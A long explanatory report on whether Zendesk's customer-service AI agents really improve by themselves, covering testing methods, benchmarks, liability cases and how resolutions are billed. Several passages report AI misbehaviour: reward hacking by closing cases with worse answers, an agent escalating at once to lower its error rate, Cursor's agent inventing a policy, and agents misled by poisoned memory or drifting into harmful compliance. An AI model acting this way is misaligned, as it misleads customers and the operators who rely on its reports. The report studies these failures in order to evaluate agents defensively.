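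Outdated policy is harder to spot, because the tickets that follow it can be numerous and consistent. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 tickets a month and shortened its return period two months ago. Of its 20,000 most recent tickets, 16,000 date from before the change. If the software kept all 16,000, tickets under the new rule would not match them in number until eight months after the change. Leaving out older tickets would solve this for refunds but would also remove examples of rare requests, for which the old answer may still be right.

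Human agents also break rules. In tickets 8 and 11 they refunded customers who were a few days late, and called it a one-off. They may have had a good reason that the ticket doesn't record, such as a long-standing customer or an earlier mistake by the shop. Of the five requests in the table made after day 30, four ended in a refund, two under the old rule and two as exceptions. A model trained on those five would treat late refunds as standard and offer them to every customer, even though the staff had meant the two exceptions as favours.

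Thomas writes that past tickets give the model "correct answers", which assumes that the staff were right. Forethought's guide warns instead about written policies that are "aspirational" and don't reflect how a team really works. Tickets record what the staff did, and help articles record what the company told its customers. When the two conflict, software can at best point this out, and someone at the company has to decide which version the AI agent should follow.

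## How to test whether the agents improve by themselves

Forethought's software drafts procedures from old tickets before an AI agent goes live. Zendesk promised that its agents would keep improving afterwards, "autonomously over time". To test this, a buyer has to know what changes when an agent improves, and who changes it.

### Weights, articles and procedures

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The shoe shop could train a model on a thousand of its refund conversations to make it better at refunds. But most companies leave the weights of the big commercial models to the firms that make them, according to Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* (2026). They can still improve an AI agent by changing what surrounds the model. The shop could add a help article about returning gifts, or rewrite its refund procedure to ask whether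 the shoes were a present. Unlike new weights, either change is easy to read and undo.

Software can make such changes alone or suggest them for a person to approve. Suggestions can save a lot of work, but if an administrator has to judge each one, the agent improves only as fast as the administrator can review them, and it is too strong to say that it improves "by itself".

### What Zendesk describes

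The Resolution Learning Loop is Zendesk's name for using past conversations to find and repair gaps in knowledge and procedures. Zendesk's fullest account of it is *Breaking through the automation glass ceiling with the Resolution Learning Loop* (Boyer, 2025), published three months before the Forethought deal. Boyer, a marketing director at Zendesk, gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer with a sudden rise in warranty claims for one piece of equipment. The AI agents have no information about the problem, so they escalate the claims.

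Zendesk's analysis tools help the staff find the cause, and an assistant called Admin Copilot recommends an automatic reply. The staff then use other tools to set up a claims workflow, build a small app for the human agents and publish an alert in the help centre. The AI agents can handle the claims once the staff have done this work.

Zendesk's other documents describe a similar division of work. Upadhyay's *Meet the Zendesk Resolution Platform* describes a Knowledge Builder that writes help articles from past tickets and an Insights Hub that recommends changes to workflows. *What is Self-Learning AI?*, a blog post by the competitor My AskAI, adds that an administrator must approve the articles before publication. In May 2026, Zendesk claimed that the loop improves automated responses "in real time" (Zendesk, 2026), but the relevant tools it listed were assistants for human teams. They included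 a Knowledge Copilot, then in early access, that identifies gaps and outdated content.

Zendesk has trained its platform on roughly 20 billion ticket interactions, but the company does not describe changing a model's weights after each customer's conversations. In March it said the loop learns "without the need for manual retraining", which fits a system that changes articles and workflows rather than weights.

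With Forethought, Zendesk promised software that would find the gaps, write the procedures and test them. Boyer's manufacturer needed staff for all three tasks. Zendesk did not say who would approve the result. It more modestly described Self-Improving Zendesk, the product it announced in November, as one that "helps teams" find and fix problems.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the shoe shop's AI agent receives the request about the birthday present and refunds the friend who bought the shoes. The customer complains to a human agent, which marks the conversation as a failure. If the customer had given up instead, the conversation might have looked resolved and the loop would never have started.

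The software then diagnoses the failure by comparing the conversation with the procedure, and finds no step for gifts. Rewriting the procedure would not fix failures that look the same from outside but have other causes, such as wrong data from the order system or a model that ignored a correct instruction. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at the food-delivery service Keeta whose failures are sorted by cause in a separate step. Only failures that the model caused go into its training, and engineers repair the rest.

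The software then proposes a change: "If the shoes were a gift, offer store credit." This is already a policy decision. If the shop has never offered store credit, the software can't determine from old tickets whether the shop should.

Past conversations are hard to use for testing the change, because the new procedure may ask questions the old one didn't. If it asks whether the shoes were a gift, the old transcript doesn't contain the customer's answer, so a second language model has to play the customer from there. In the simulations that Jiang and colleagues built, this model is given only the information a real customer would have seen, and a separate program keeps the business records. The agent passes only if the records show the refund, regardless of what it told the customer.

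Say the shop tests the change on 300 refund requests, 12 of them about gifts. The old procedure handles 2 of the 12 correctly and the new one handles 11. But the new one also fails on 5 other requests that the old one got right. In each, the customer had bought the shoes as a gift, kept them, and wanted the money back on their own card. The agent offered store credit because the shoes "were a gift". An administrator who looked only at the total would see a gain of 4 and approve the change. Reading the failures would lead them to change the wording to "if the customer received the shoes as a gift" and run the test again. The shop can then use the new version for a tenth of refund requests and keep the old one ready.

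Zendesk already offers a simulator for this kind of test, which generates conversations from scenarios that the customer writes, according to its guide *Best practices for testing AI agents*. The guide recommends testers who did not build the agent, because the builders may steer the conversations along paths they know. The testers record problems in a shared file, and someone updates the settings. For the agents to improve without people, the software would have to write the gift scenario itself after the first failure and determine the right answer.

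### A rate that rises without learning

Most companies watch the resolution rate, the share of requests that the AI agent settles. It can rise even if the agent has learned nothing. Suppose the shop's agent settles 80% of easy requests, such as where a parcel is, and 20% of hard ones, such as a disputed refund. Its resolution rate will rise if easy requests become a larger share of the total.

| | Share in January | Settled in January | Share in June | Settled in June |
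|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 50% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Hard requests | 50% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| All requests | 100% | 50% | 100% | 59% |

In January half the requests are easy, so the rate is 0.5 × 80% plus 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. By June the carrier is late more often and more customers ask about parcels, so easy requests make up 65% of the total. The rate rises to 0.65 × 80% plus 0.35 × 20%, or 59%, even though the agent is exactly as good as before at both kinds of request.

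A change in the mix of cases can also hide real progress. If the agent improved to 85% on easy cases and 25% on hard ones while the mix moved to 35% easy and 65% hard, the overall rate would fall to 46%.

Another possible cause is a better language model. Salesforce points out that new models arrive every few months and that all companies get the upgrade, whether or not their agents learn from experience. A shop's staff may also have written better articles. Both changes help the shop's customers, but neither is evidence of a learning loop.

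### A fair test

The shop can rule out the change in the mix of requests as the cause of an improvement by testing every version on the same requests. It might choose 300 past requests from all its topics and write down the right outcome for each. It should hide this test set from the software that proposes changes, which could otherwise tailor the procedures to those 300 requests. When the returns policy changes, the shop has to update the expected outcomes and run every version again.

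Test requests go out of date, however, and simulated customers are more orderly than real ones. So the shop should also freeze a copy of the agent on the first day and send it a random share of live requests, while the learning version gets the rest. Both versions then handle the same mix of requests, including during the Christmas rush. They should also run on the same language model. If the shop shortens its return period, it must update both versions, or the frozen copy will do worse for a reason unrelated to learning.

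The results should be separate for each type of request, so that a gain on parcels cannot hide a loss on refunds. That takes many conversations. If each version settles about half its requests, 1,000 conversations per version give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference between them, and about 4,800 per version give a margin of 2 points. The shop would need almost five months to reach the 2-point margin at 2,000 tickets a month, the minimum that Forethought asks for, and longer to reach it for each type of request.

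This shows whether the agent improved, but not whether it did so by itself. To test that, the shop needs a third version that receives only the changes software made without anyone approving or editing them. If the frozen copy settles 50%, the automatic version 52%, and the version that staff also work on 60%, the software alone contributed 2 of the 10 points. Its suggestions may have contributed to the other 8, so the shop should also record how many hours the staff spent.

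*AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from experience, similarly keeps the final test fixed and varies the experience that comes before it. Experience helped some models, but all of them lost much of their gain when the researchers withdrew hints. A customer could likewise find that an agent stops improving when the vendor's consultants leave.

### Agents that did learn

Jiang and colleagues report the most relevant experiment, because their agent served real customers and learned from its own failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was answering Keeta's customers in seven regions of the Middle East, Brazil and Hong Kong, and Keeta wanted to replace it with a smaller model of its own. Keeta trained the model on old conversations and then updated its weights five times between August and October 2026. It tested every version on the same 559 simulated cases and kept GPT-5.4 on part of the live traffic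 throughout for comparison.

| | First version | After one update | After five updates | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Conversations with a confirmed error | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | −8.0 points | +1.7 points | |

The agent clearly made fewer errors. Its final lead in satisfaction was small enough to be chance, so it is fair to conclude only that it caught up with GPT-5.4. After the first update, the agent did better in simulations but fell further behind in satisfaction, which a company testing only in simulation would have missed. Few customers leave ratings, though, so some of that widening gap may also be chance.

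Jiang and colleagues also tried another training method, which taught the model to hand conversations to a human agent in its first turn. Because the model then made hardly any decisions, its error rate fell to 1.9%, slightly lower than the final version's, but it passed only 15.1% of the cases.

This loop relied on a separate, more powerful model to find and diagnose the failures and write the corrections, and on a person to approve each release. Jiang and colleagues describe their agent as self-improving in its weights and training experience, but "not autonomous".

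A loop that doesn't change the model's weights is closer to what Zendesk describes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents a memory where they could write rules after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that". The agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each. With Mistral Large, an open model, the success rate averaged 6.4% without memory. It rose to 10.3% when the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, these corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

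The agents without memory did not improve from one round to the next, which is good evidence that the rules caused the improvement. But the feedback was always right, which no support team can guarantee, and the agents saw the same requests again. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that sells the memory system. Their results suggest that an occasional correction from a human agent helps much more than a success or failure mark. Mistral Large gained 10.6 points with corrections, compared with 3.9 with the marks.

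At Airbnb, too, the useful feedback came from people. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human agents compared suggested replies, explained why they used or rejected them, and pointed out missing knowledge. Helpfulness rose by 8.4%, and retraining took weeks instead of months.

Adding knowledge is easier to automate. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support system that stores human analysts' answers for reuse and deletes entries that have proved misleading. The system in *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) finds questions in call transcripts that the knowledge base does not cover. The company using it can choose whether the system adds the answers automatically or sends them to a manager.

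### When learning does harm

Boyer writes that a customer's automated resolution rate "can only get better". Several experiments contradict this.

An agent that learns from its own records can learn something false and keep it. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in agents' memories, and their failure rate rose by 43 percentage points. The agents cited the false record in 97% of their wrong answers, and 80% of the planted errors remained at the end of the dialogue. One false note that returns are free for 60 days could mislead the shoe shop's agent for months.

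*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later work, from which the agent then derives the same rule again. If the shop's agent grants late refunds because of the false note, its new tickets will contain late refunds, which will look like evidence for the 60 days. This can happen without an attacker. In the experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent wrote to its own store in good faith, and the share of false records still reached 99%. The experimenters designed the set-up to study contamination, so the result is not a forecast for an ordinary help desk.

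Agents can also lose old skills as they learn. According to *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), new memories can displace useful older ones, and developers miss the loss if they measure only progress on new tasks. The 5 refunds that the shop's new gift rule broke are a small example. The fixed test set must therefore include many requests that the agent already handles well.

The test should also include requests the agent should refuse. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to carry out harmful instructions after learning from entirely harmless tasks, and did not recover. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that an agent in a simulated service job got worse abruptly, so a quarterly check might come too late. For example, a shop's agent might learn that refunds get good ratings and start offering them to people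 who only asked a question.

Salesforce similarly warns that if the software rewards closed cases, the agent may learn to close them faster with shorter, less helpful answers. Its score would then rise while the service got worse. How Zendesk checks that a request is really resolved therefore affects what the agents learn as well as what customers pay.

### Forrester's doubt and Zendesk's evidence

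After Zendesk's conference in May 2026, the Forrester analyst Leggett wrote that the company "has yet to prove the true autonomy" of the loop. Leggett's account of the conference suggests why proving it will be difficult. Eggemeier said at the conference that 27% of knowledge items were ready for AI agents immediately, and that a specific gap in knowledge was blocking another 28%. Leggett argues that better articles alone will not close those gaps. Someone has to turn policies written for people, who can cope with vague wording, into exact conditions and exceptions. The games company Supercell has already reorganised its support department for this sort of work.

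Zendesk's best evidence is its customers' results. Pearce reports in *The Best AI Experiences Are Self-Improving* that the streaming service BritBox handles 47% of interactions with AI agents and has cut resolution times by 27%. Boyer reports that the ticket seller SeatGeek automated more than half of its support and more than doubled its satisfaction scores, and that Lyon airport reached an automation rate of 85%. These companies evidently gained from Zendesk's AI, but the figures have no comparison group and do not separate what the agents learned after launch from what the staff set up.

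Upadhyay's example of Freedom Furniture comes closer to the loop. The retailer used Zendesk's AI recommendations to improve how it routed and escalated cases, and cut resolution time by over 90%. That is decent evidence that the recommendations helped, although a before-and-after figure can't rule out other causes. But people were evidently acting on the recommendations, so the example doesn't show that the agents improve by themselves. Zendesk has enough traffic to answer Leggett much more directly by freezing an agent at a few willing customers and publishing the comparison after six months.

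Salesforce makes nearly the same promise about its own product, Casey, the Help Agent. In a webinar announcement, Salesforce says that Casey analyses past cases, finds gaps, and builds, tests and deploys workflows to fill them, with human control before anything goes live. Salesforce is clearer about approval than Zendesk was in March. The announcement offers an interview with a customer, the education software company PowerSchool, but no figures.

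According to Salesforce, agents that learn what to remember and retrieve are ready for everyday use, but software that restructures an agent's own workflow is still an area of active research. Zendesk promised something between the two, since generating a refund procedure is more than adding an article and less than redesigning the agent.

Salesforce's experience on its own help site suggests that a high resolution rate can overstate how much an AI agent reduces support cases. By mid-2025 the agent there was resolving 84% of queries, but support cases had fallen by only 5%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. Many of those queries probably came from people who would otherwise have searched the help pages and never opened a case. An earlier agent on the site had mistaken questions about a product called "live chat" for requests to talk to a person, and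 the Salesforce launch team concluded that coaching it would require human oversight.

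## How to test an agent that acts without a person

An AI agent that only answers from help articles can mislead a customer, but one that can issue refunds can also lose the company money, even if it never learns anything new. In its March announcement, Zendesk promised agents that would design and carry out multi-step procedures, resolve complex phone calls on their own, and work in business systems that have no API. Each ability has its own risks, so a buyer should test each one separately.

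### Refunds, phone calls and screens

In a long procedure, small error rates add up. If the shoe shop's agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a refund takes six steps, it gets the whole refund right only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). Some errors are much worse than others. A customer who gets a wrong tracking link has to send another message, but the shop may never recover a refund that went to the wrong card.

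On the phone, the agent first has to hear the customer correctly. If it hears each digit correctly 99% of the time, it will get a ten-digit account number wrong in about one call in ten. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes how one misheard letter in a confirmation code makes the identity check and every later step fail. That is annoying but fairly safe. It is more dangerous if the misheard number belongs to another customer, so the agent should read the number back and check a second detail, such as the postcode, before it changes anything.

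An API is a better choice than computer use when a shop can get one, because computer use widens the agent's access. With an API, the shop can limit the agent to the requests it needs. If the agent logs in through the screen with an employee's account, it can do whatever that employee can, which may include deleting orders or exporting the customer list. Models also still make mistakes when they work this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task.

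### Simulated customers and a final look at the database

The best-known tests of customer service agents belong to the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family from Sierra, a Zendesk competitor. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent a written policy and tools for reading and changing a company's database. A second language model plays the customer, as in Keeta's simulations, and follows instructions that the agent cannot see.

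In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the final database shows the bottle's return and no other change, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

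Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses some policy violations. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step still passes because the final database is correct.

Later versions were harder. τ²-bench, which its co-creator Barres dates to June 2025, added a telecom company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), agents' success fell by 18 to 25 points when they had to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves. τ³-bench added phone calls and a bank in March 2026.

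*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer requests at a bank with 698 internal documents, about 19 of which are needed for an average task. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all their disputes, and many agents paid the credits without checking.

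In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The best systems now do much better. The first three rows below come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a corrected Japanese version published in October. The banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, and the phone score comes from *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026).

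| Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, in Japanese | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Retail, in Japanese | 85.1% | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Telecom, in Japanese | 99.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Phone calls, average of six languages | 75.1% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 |

The record score in banking has doubled since March, when it was 25.5%. Voice agents have improved even faster. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent completed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents completed about 85%.

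Results for phone calls varied widely around the average. The other four voice set-ups that Ray and colleagues tested completed only 36 to 56% of tasks, and Grok needed almost 25 minutes per call, about twice as long as the others. The GPT and Gemini agents found the caller's record in 81 to 85% of English calls but only 26 to 56% of Korean calls. Korean callers give their family name first, and the agents often entered the names in the wrong order. In an earlier test, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that accents reduced the success rate of xAI's agent on clear audio by 38% but hardly affected Google's.

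These scores are for language models in a standard set-up, so they do not show how well Zendesk's or Forethought's products work. The tests also contain errors. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions did not make clear which of several payment cards to use. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The original scoring also left out conversations in which the agent repeatedly gave an empty reply, which raised the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 28.7% to 93.3%.

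The simulated customers also make mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable substitutes for real people. Shi, Zytek and colleagues checked 194 banking conversations and found critical errors by the simulated customer in only four. In the Japanese retail tasks, however, a model that reviewed the failures of one strong agent, GLM-5.2, attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A buyer running such a test should therefore read the failed conversations before blaming the agent.

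Zendesk also promised agents that design procedures, which is harder than following them. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could build a complete customer service agent when given a business's records, existing code and a client with requirements. The best system, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference version built by experts. Building a whole agent is a broader task than drafting one refund procedure, but the gap is a good reason to test procedures drafted by software at least as strictly as those drafted by staff.

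### Why one success is not enough

A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task once, but a shop receives the same kind of request repeatedly, in slightly different words, and a language model may respond differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

Suppose the shop runs one refund request n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimate is

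pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 trials, there are C(10,4) = 210 groups of four, and C(9,4) = 126 of them leave out the failed trial. So pass^4 is 126/210, or 60%, although the agent succeeded 90% of the time.

For a whole test, pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over all tasks. You can't calculate it from the overall success rate alone. Suppose one agent always fails at gift refunds, which are 10% of the tasks, and always succeeds at the rest. Another fails at random one time in ten on every task. Both succeed 90% of the time, but pass^4 is 90% for the first agent and about 66% for the second. The first is easier to make safe, because the shop can send gift refunds to human agents.

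Real agents are a mixture of the two. In 2024, GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If its failures had been purely random, the second figure would have been 2%. On the banking tasks in March 2026, GPT-5.2 with one search method passed 24.7% on a single attempt and 13.4% on all four of four attempts.

Even a very reliable agent makes errors when it handles many cases. If the shoe shop pays 100 refunds a month and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a month without a wrong refund is about 37%.

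### What Air Canada and Cursor had to answer for

A chatbot can cause a loss without accessing a database. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later a flight back, for C$1,630.36 in total, and applied for the lower fare within the week.

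Air Canada refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Negligent misrepresentation means giving someone false information without reasonable care, causing them a loss when they rely on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's link to the correct policy was no defence either, since customers had no reason to trust one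 part of the site more than another.

Rivers calculated that the bereavement fares would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the C$650.88 difference from what the passenger had paid. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the airline defended itself poorly. It did not produce the contract terms it relied on or give any information about how the chatbot worked, so the cause of the wrong answer is unknown. The reasoning still applies easily to a modern AI agent, because its owner also chooses to put it in front of customers.

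Cursor, a code editor, had a similar failure in April 2025, when its AI support agent invented a rule. Switching between devices logged some users out, and one asked the support team why. According to eWeek, the agent's reply, signed "Sam", said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

The reply spread through Reddit and Hacker News, and Fortune writes that users reported cancelling their subscriptions and complained about the lack of transparency. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then corrected the reply on Reddit. If the users' reports are right, the company lost customers over the reply even though the agent had changed no records and paid out no money.

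A test that checks only the final database could miss both failures. The shop also has to check what the agent tells people, especially when the right answer is "I don't know". Shi, Zytek and colleagues include two banking tasks in which the information is missing and the agent must not make it up.

### Telling customers that they are talking to software

Cursor's users were angry partly because they had taken Sam for a person. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. Under this rule, an AI agent that signs its emails "Sam" and gives no hint that it is AI would be hard to defend.

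The AI Act gives customers no general right to reach a human agent, but other EU laws do so in particular situations:

- The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human review. A refused loan could qualify, but a refused shoe refund probably would not.
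- The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces and other intermediary services to offer users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools.
- Under rules that member states had to apply from June 2026, consumers who buy financial services online can ask for a person before signing if the seller uses a chatbot, and in justified cases afterwards.

California's bot disclosure law is narrower. Since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law does not hold a company liable if it clearly discloses the bot. A conversation about a late parcel may not involve a sale, so the law may not apply. The law also does not give customers a right to a human agent.

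A shop with customers in both places can easily avoid most of these distinctions by telling customers in the first message that they are talking to an AI agent and how to reach a person.

### An acceptance test for the shoe shop

Before the shop lets an AI agent pay refunds alone, it should settle six things, in this order.

The first step is to limit the agent's permissions. The agent needs to read orders and delivery dates and to refund a purchase to the original card. It doesn't need to change a customer's bank details or delete an account, so its tools should not allow either. If the agent works through the screen, the shop should create a separate login for it with equally narrow rights. The shop's systems should enforce these limits, because a model can ignore a written instruction. In τ-bench, for example, the database rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile,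 but the baggage rules are only in the written policy, so the agent can get them wrong.

The next step is to set spending limits. At 100 refunds a month and an average of $90, the shop normally pays about $300 a day, so it could allow the agent $150 per refund and $600 per day. If a faulty procedure led the agent to approve every request from Saturday morning, the shop would lose at most $1,200 by Monday. Without the daily limit, the loss would depend on how quickly customers noticed.

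The shop then chooses which actions the AI agent can prepare but a human agent must approve. Good candidates are refunds above the limit, exceptions to the returns policy and any payment to someone other than the customer. The approver should see the order and the relevant rule next to the proposed refund. If the AI agent asks for approval too often, people will start clicking "yes" without reading, so small and routine refunds should not need approval.

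With these controls in place, the shop can test the agent on 100 past tickets, running each ten times with simulated customers and a copy of the order system so that no real money moves. The tickets should include one about a gift, one with a question that the policy doesn't answer, one with two requests that must be handled in a certain order, and one in which the customer falsely claims that a manager has already agreed. For a phone agent, the shop should add background noise and its own customers' accents. The results might look like this.

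| Number of requests | Successes in ten trials | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2% |
| All 100 | | 96% | 89% |

Despite the 96% result, the agent succeeds only about half the time on the five requests in the third row, so the shop should send requests of that kind to human agents until it has found the cause. It should also count forbidden actions separately, since one refund to a stranger matters more than several unnecessary escalations. Artificial Analysis applies this principle in AutomationBench-AA, its test of business workflows, by giving an agent that breaks a rule zero for the whole task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed only 41.6% of the workflows fully and without a violation.

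An agent that makes no wrong payment in 1,000 independent conversations could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, or one wrong payment every three months or so at 100 refunds a month. Ten runs of the same request are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The limited release therefore has to be big enough to reveal problems. Suppose the AI agent gets one real refund in 20 wrong. A release of ten refunds would show no error about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% for a release of 50. The shop could have human agents approve every refund in the first month, then let the AI agent pay small ones alone and have someone check each of the first 50. The shop should start with chat, add phone calls once chat works well, and add computer use last. Forethought's AI QA and Analytics API can help with the checking. The API is an add-on that supplies data on when the AI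 agent hands over to people, according to Zendesk.

Finally, the shop needs a way to return to its old procedure. Before the release, it should decide what will stop the agent, such as a single payment to the wrong person or two days in a row at the spending limit, and who is allowed to stop it at night. It should rehearse the switch by sending all refund requests to human agents for an hour, which also shows whether enough of them remain to take over. Restoring the old procedure does not undo what the agent has already paid or promised. Air Canada, for example, still owed Moffatt the money even though it planned to correct its chatbot. The shop therefore also needs a log from which it can find every affected customer.

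## How a resolved request is counted and charged for

Zendesk charges the shoe shop for each automated resolution, which is a request that the shop's AI agent settles without a human agent. Few customers say whether they got what they needed, so Zendesk has to infer it. How it does this affects both the shop's bill and the success rate on the shop's dashboard.

### Three tiers and a 72-hour wait

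On 18 May 2026 Zendesk began sorting conversations into three tiers. It charges for only one of them.

| Tier | What happened | Charged |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The AI agent helped, perhaps by asking for the order number, and a human agent finished the job | No |
| Contained resolution | The AI agent answered and the customer asked for nothing more, but the conversation failed Zendesk's check | No |
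| Verified resolution | The AI agent answered, the customer asked for nothing more, and the conversation passed the check | Yes |

Conversations with nothing but small talk or standard replies count as "unassisted", a status that Zendesk (2026) announced in April, and cost nothing.

Once the customer has been silent for 72 hours, a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. In May, Zendesk described every charge as "independently confirmed" by a dedicated evaluation model. That model is separate from the AI agent that talked to the customer, but Zendesk runs both.

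Because the model assesses the text of the conversation, it can miss what happens afterwards. Suppose a customer asks on Monday about a late parcel, and the AI agent sends a tracking link and promises delivery on Friday. The customer is content and stops writing. On Thursday the model classes the request as resolved because a clear question got a clear answer, and the shop pays. On Friday the parcel doesn't come, so the customer writes again and a human agent has to handle the problem.

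### The rules of 2024 and the customers who had left

Zendesk's original rules had no such check. In the version it published in spring 2024, a chatbot conversation counted as resolved if it met three conditions: the bot had recommended an article, written an answer or reached the end of a scripted dialogue; it had not transferred the customer to a human agent; and the customer had done nothing for 72 hours. A conversation could therefore count as resolved even if the customer had given up in frustration.

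Zendesk invited comments in a forum thread opened by Shawna11, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024). On 2 May 2024 a customer, AI83, complained there that Zendesk would charge $1.50 for conversations in which the client had "just left", and that these made up about 60% of the company's counted resolutions. If all of those clients had left without help, the price per request actually settled was $3.75. AI83 added that a human agent in South Asia could settle a ticket for a quarter of what the bot cost.

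The 60% probably overestimates failures, since many people close the window as soon as they have their tracking link. But other customers in the thread had read their conversations and were also unhappy. One, Winslow, expected to pay for 2,100 resolutions in a month, of which Winslow's own customers had confirmed only 401. Winslow also reviewed 192 of the counted conversations and said that at least 40% would have led to a serious talk with the agent if a human had handled them.

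Later in May, Zendesk replied that it had corrected one cause, conversations that ended with the bot failing to understand the customer. It added an AI evaluation for the pricing that began in August 2024, before it introduced the three tiers. At that time, the model only had to confirm that the bot's response was "relevant". A link to the returns policy is relevant to a request for a gift refund but doesn't settle it. The current test is stricter, at least as written, because it asks whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The 2024 complaints therefore don't show how often the check is wrong today, and Zendesk has not published an error rate.

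### A month of 10,000 conversations

Suppose an online shop has 10,000 conversations in a month, and each contains a real request. The AI agent escalates 3,500 of them. In the other 6,500, the customer stops replying. The AI agent has settled 4,800 of these requests, and the remaining 1,700 customers gave up, phoned the shop or bought elsewhere.

Suppose also that the check passes 95% of the settled requests and, wrongly, 25% of the unsettled ones.

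| | Passed the check | Failed the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 4,560 | 240 | 4,800 |
| Not settled | 425 | 1,275 | 1,700 |
| Total | 4,985 | 1,515 | 6,500 |

Zendesk bills the 4,985 conversations that passed. At the advance price of $1.50 each, the shop pays $7,477.50. Of that, $637.50 is for 425 requests (8.5% of those billed) that the AI agent did not settle. The shop also gets 240 settled requests free, which would have cost $360, so it effectively pays about $1.56 per settled request.

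The same month yields three success rates:

- 65% of the conversations ended without a human agent.
- 49.9% were verified resolutions.
- 48% were truly settled by the AI agent.

The last two are close only because the errors partly cancel, with 425 requests wrongly passed and 240 wrongly failed.

Until May 2026, Zendesk's "automated resolution rate" was the number of verified resolutions divided by all conversations, so this shop's dashboard would have displayed 49.9%. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) added contained resolutions to the numerator. The same month now gives 65%, although the AI agent's performance and the bill haven't changed. Zendesk warned customers that they might see an increase. It also recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard's charts don't show the jump, but they will no longer match a report the shop saved in April.

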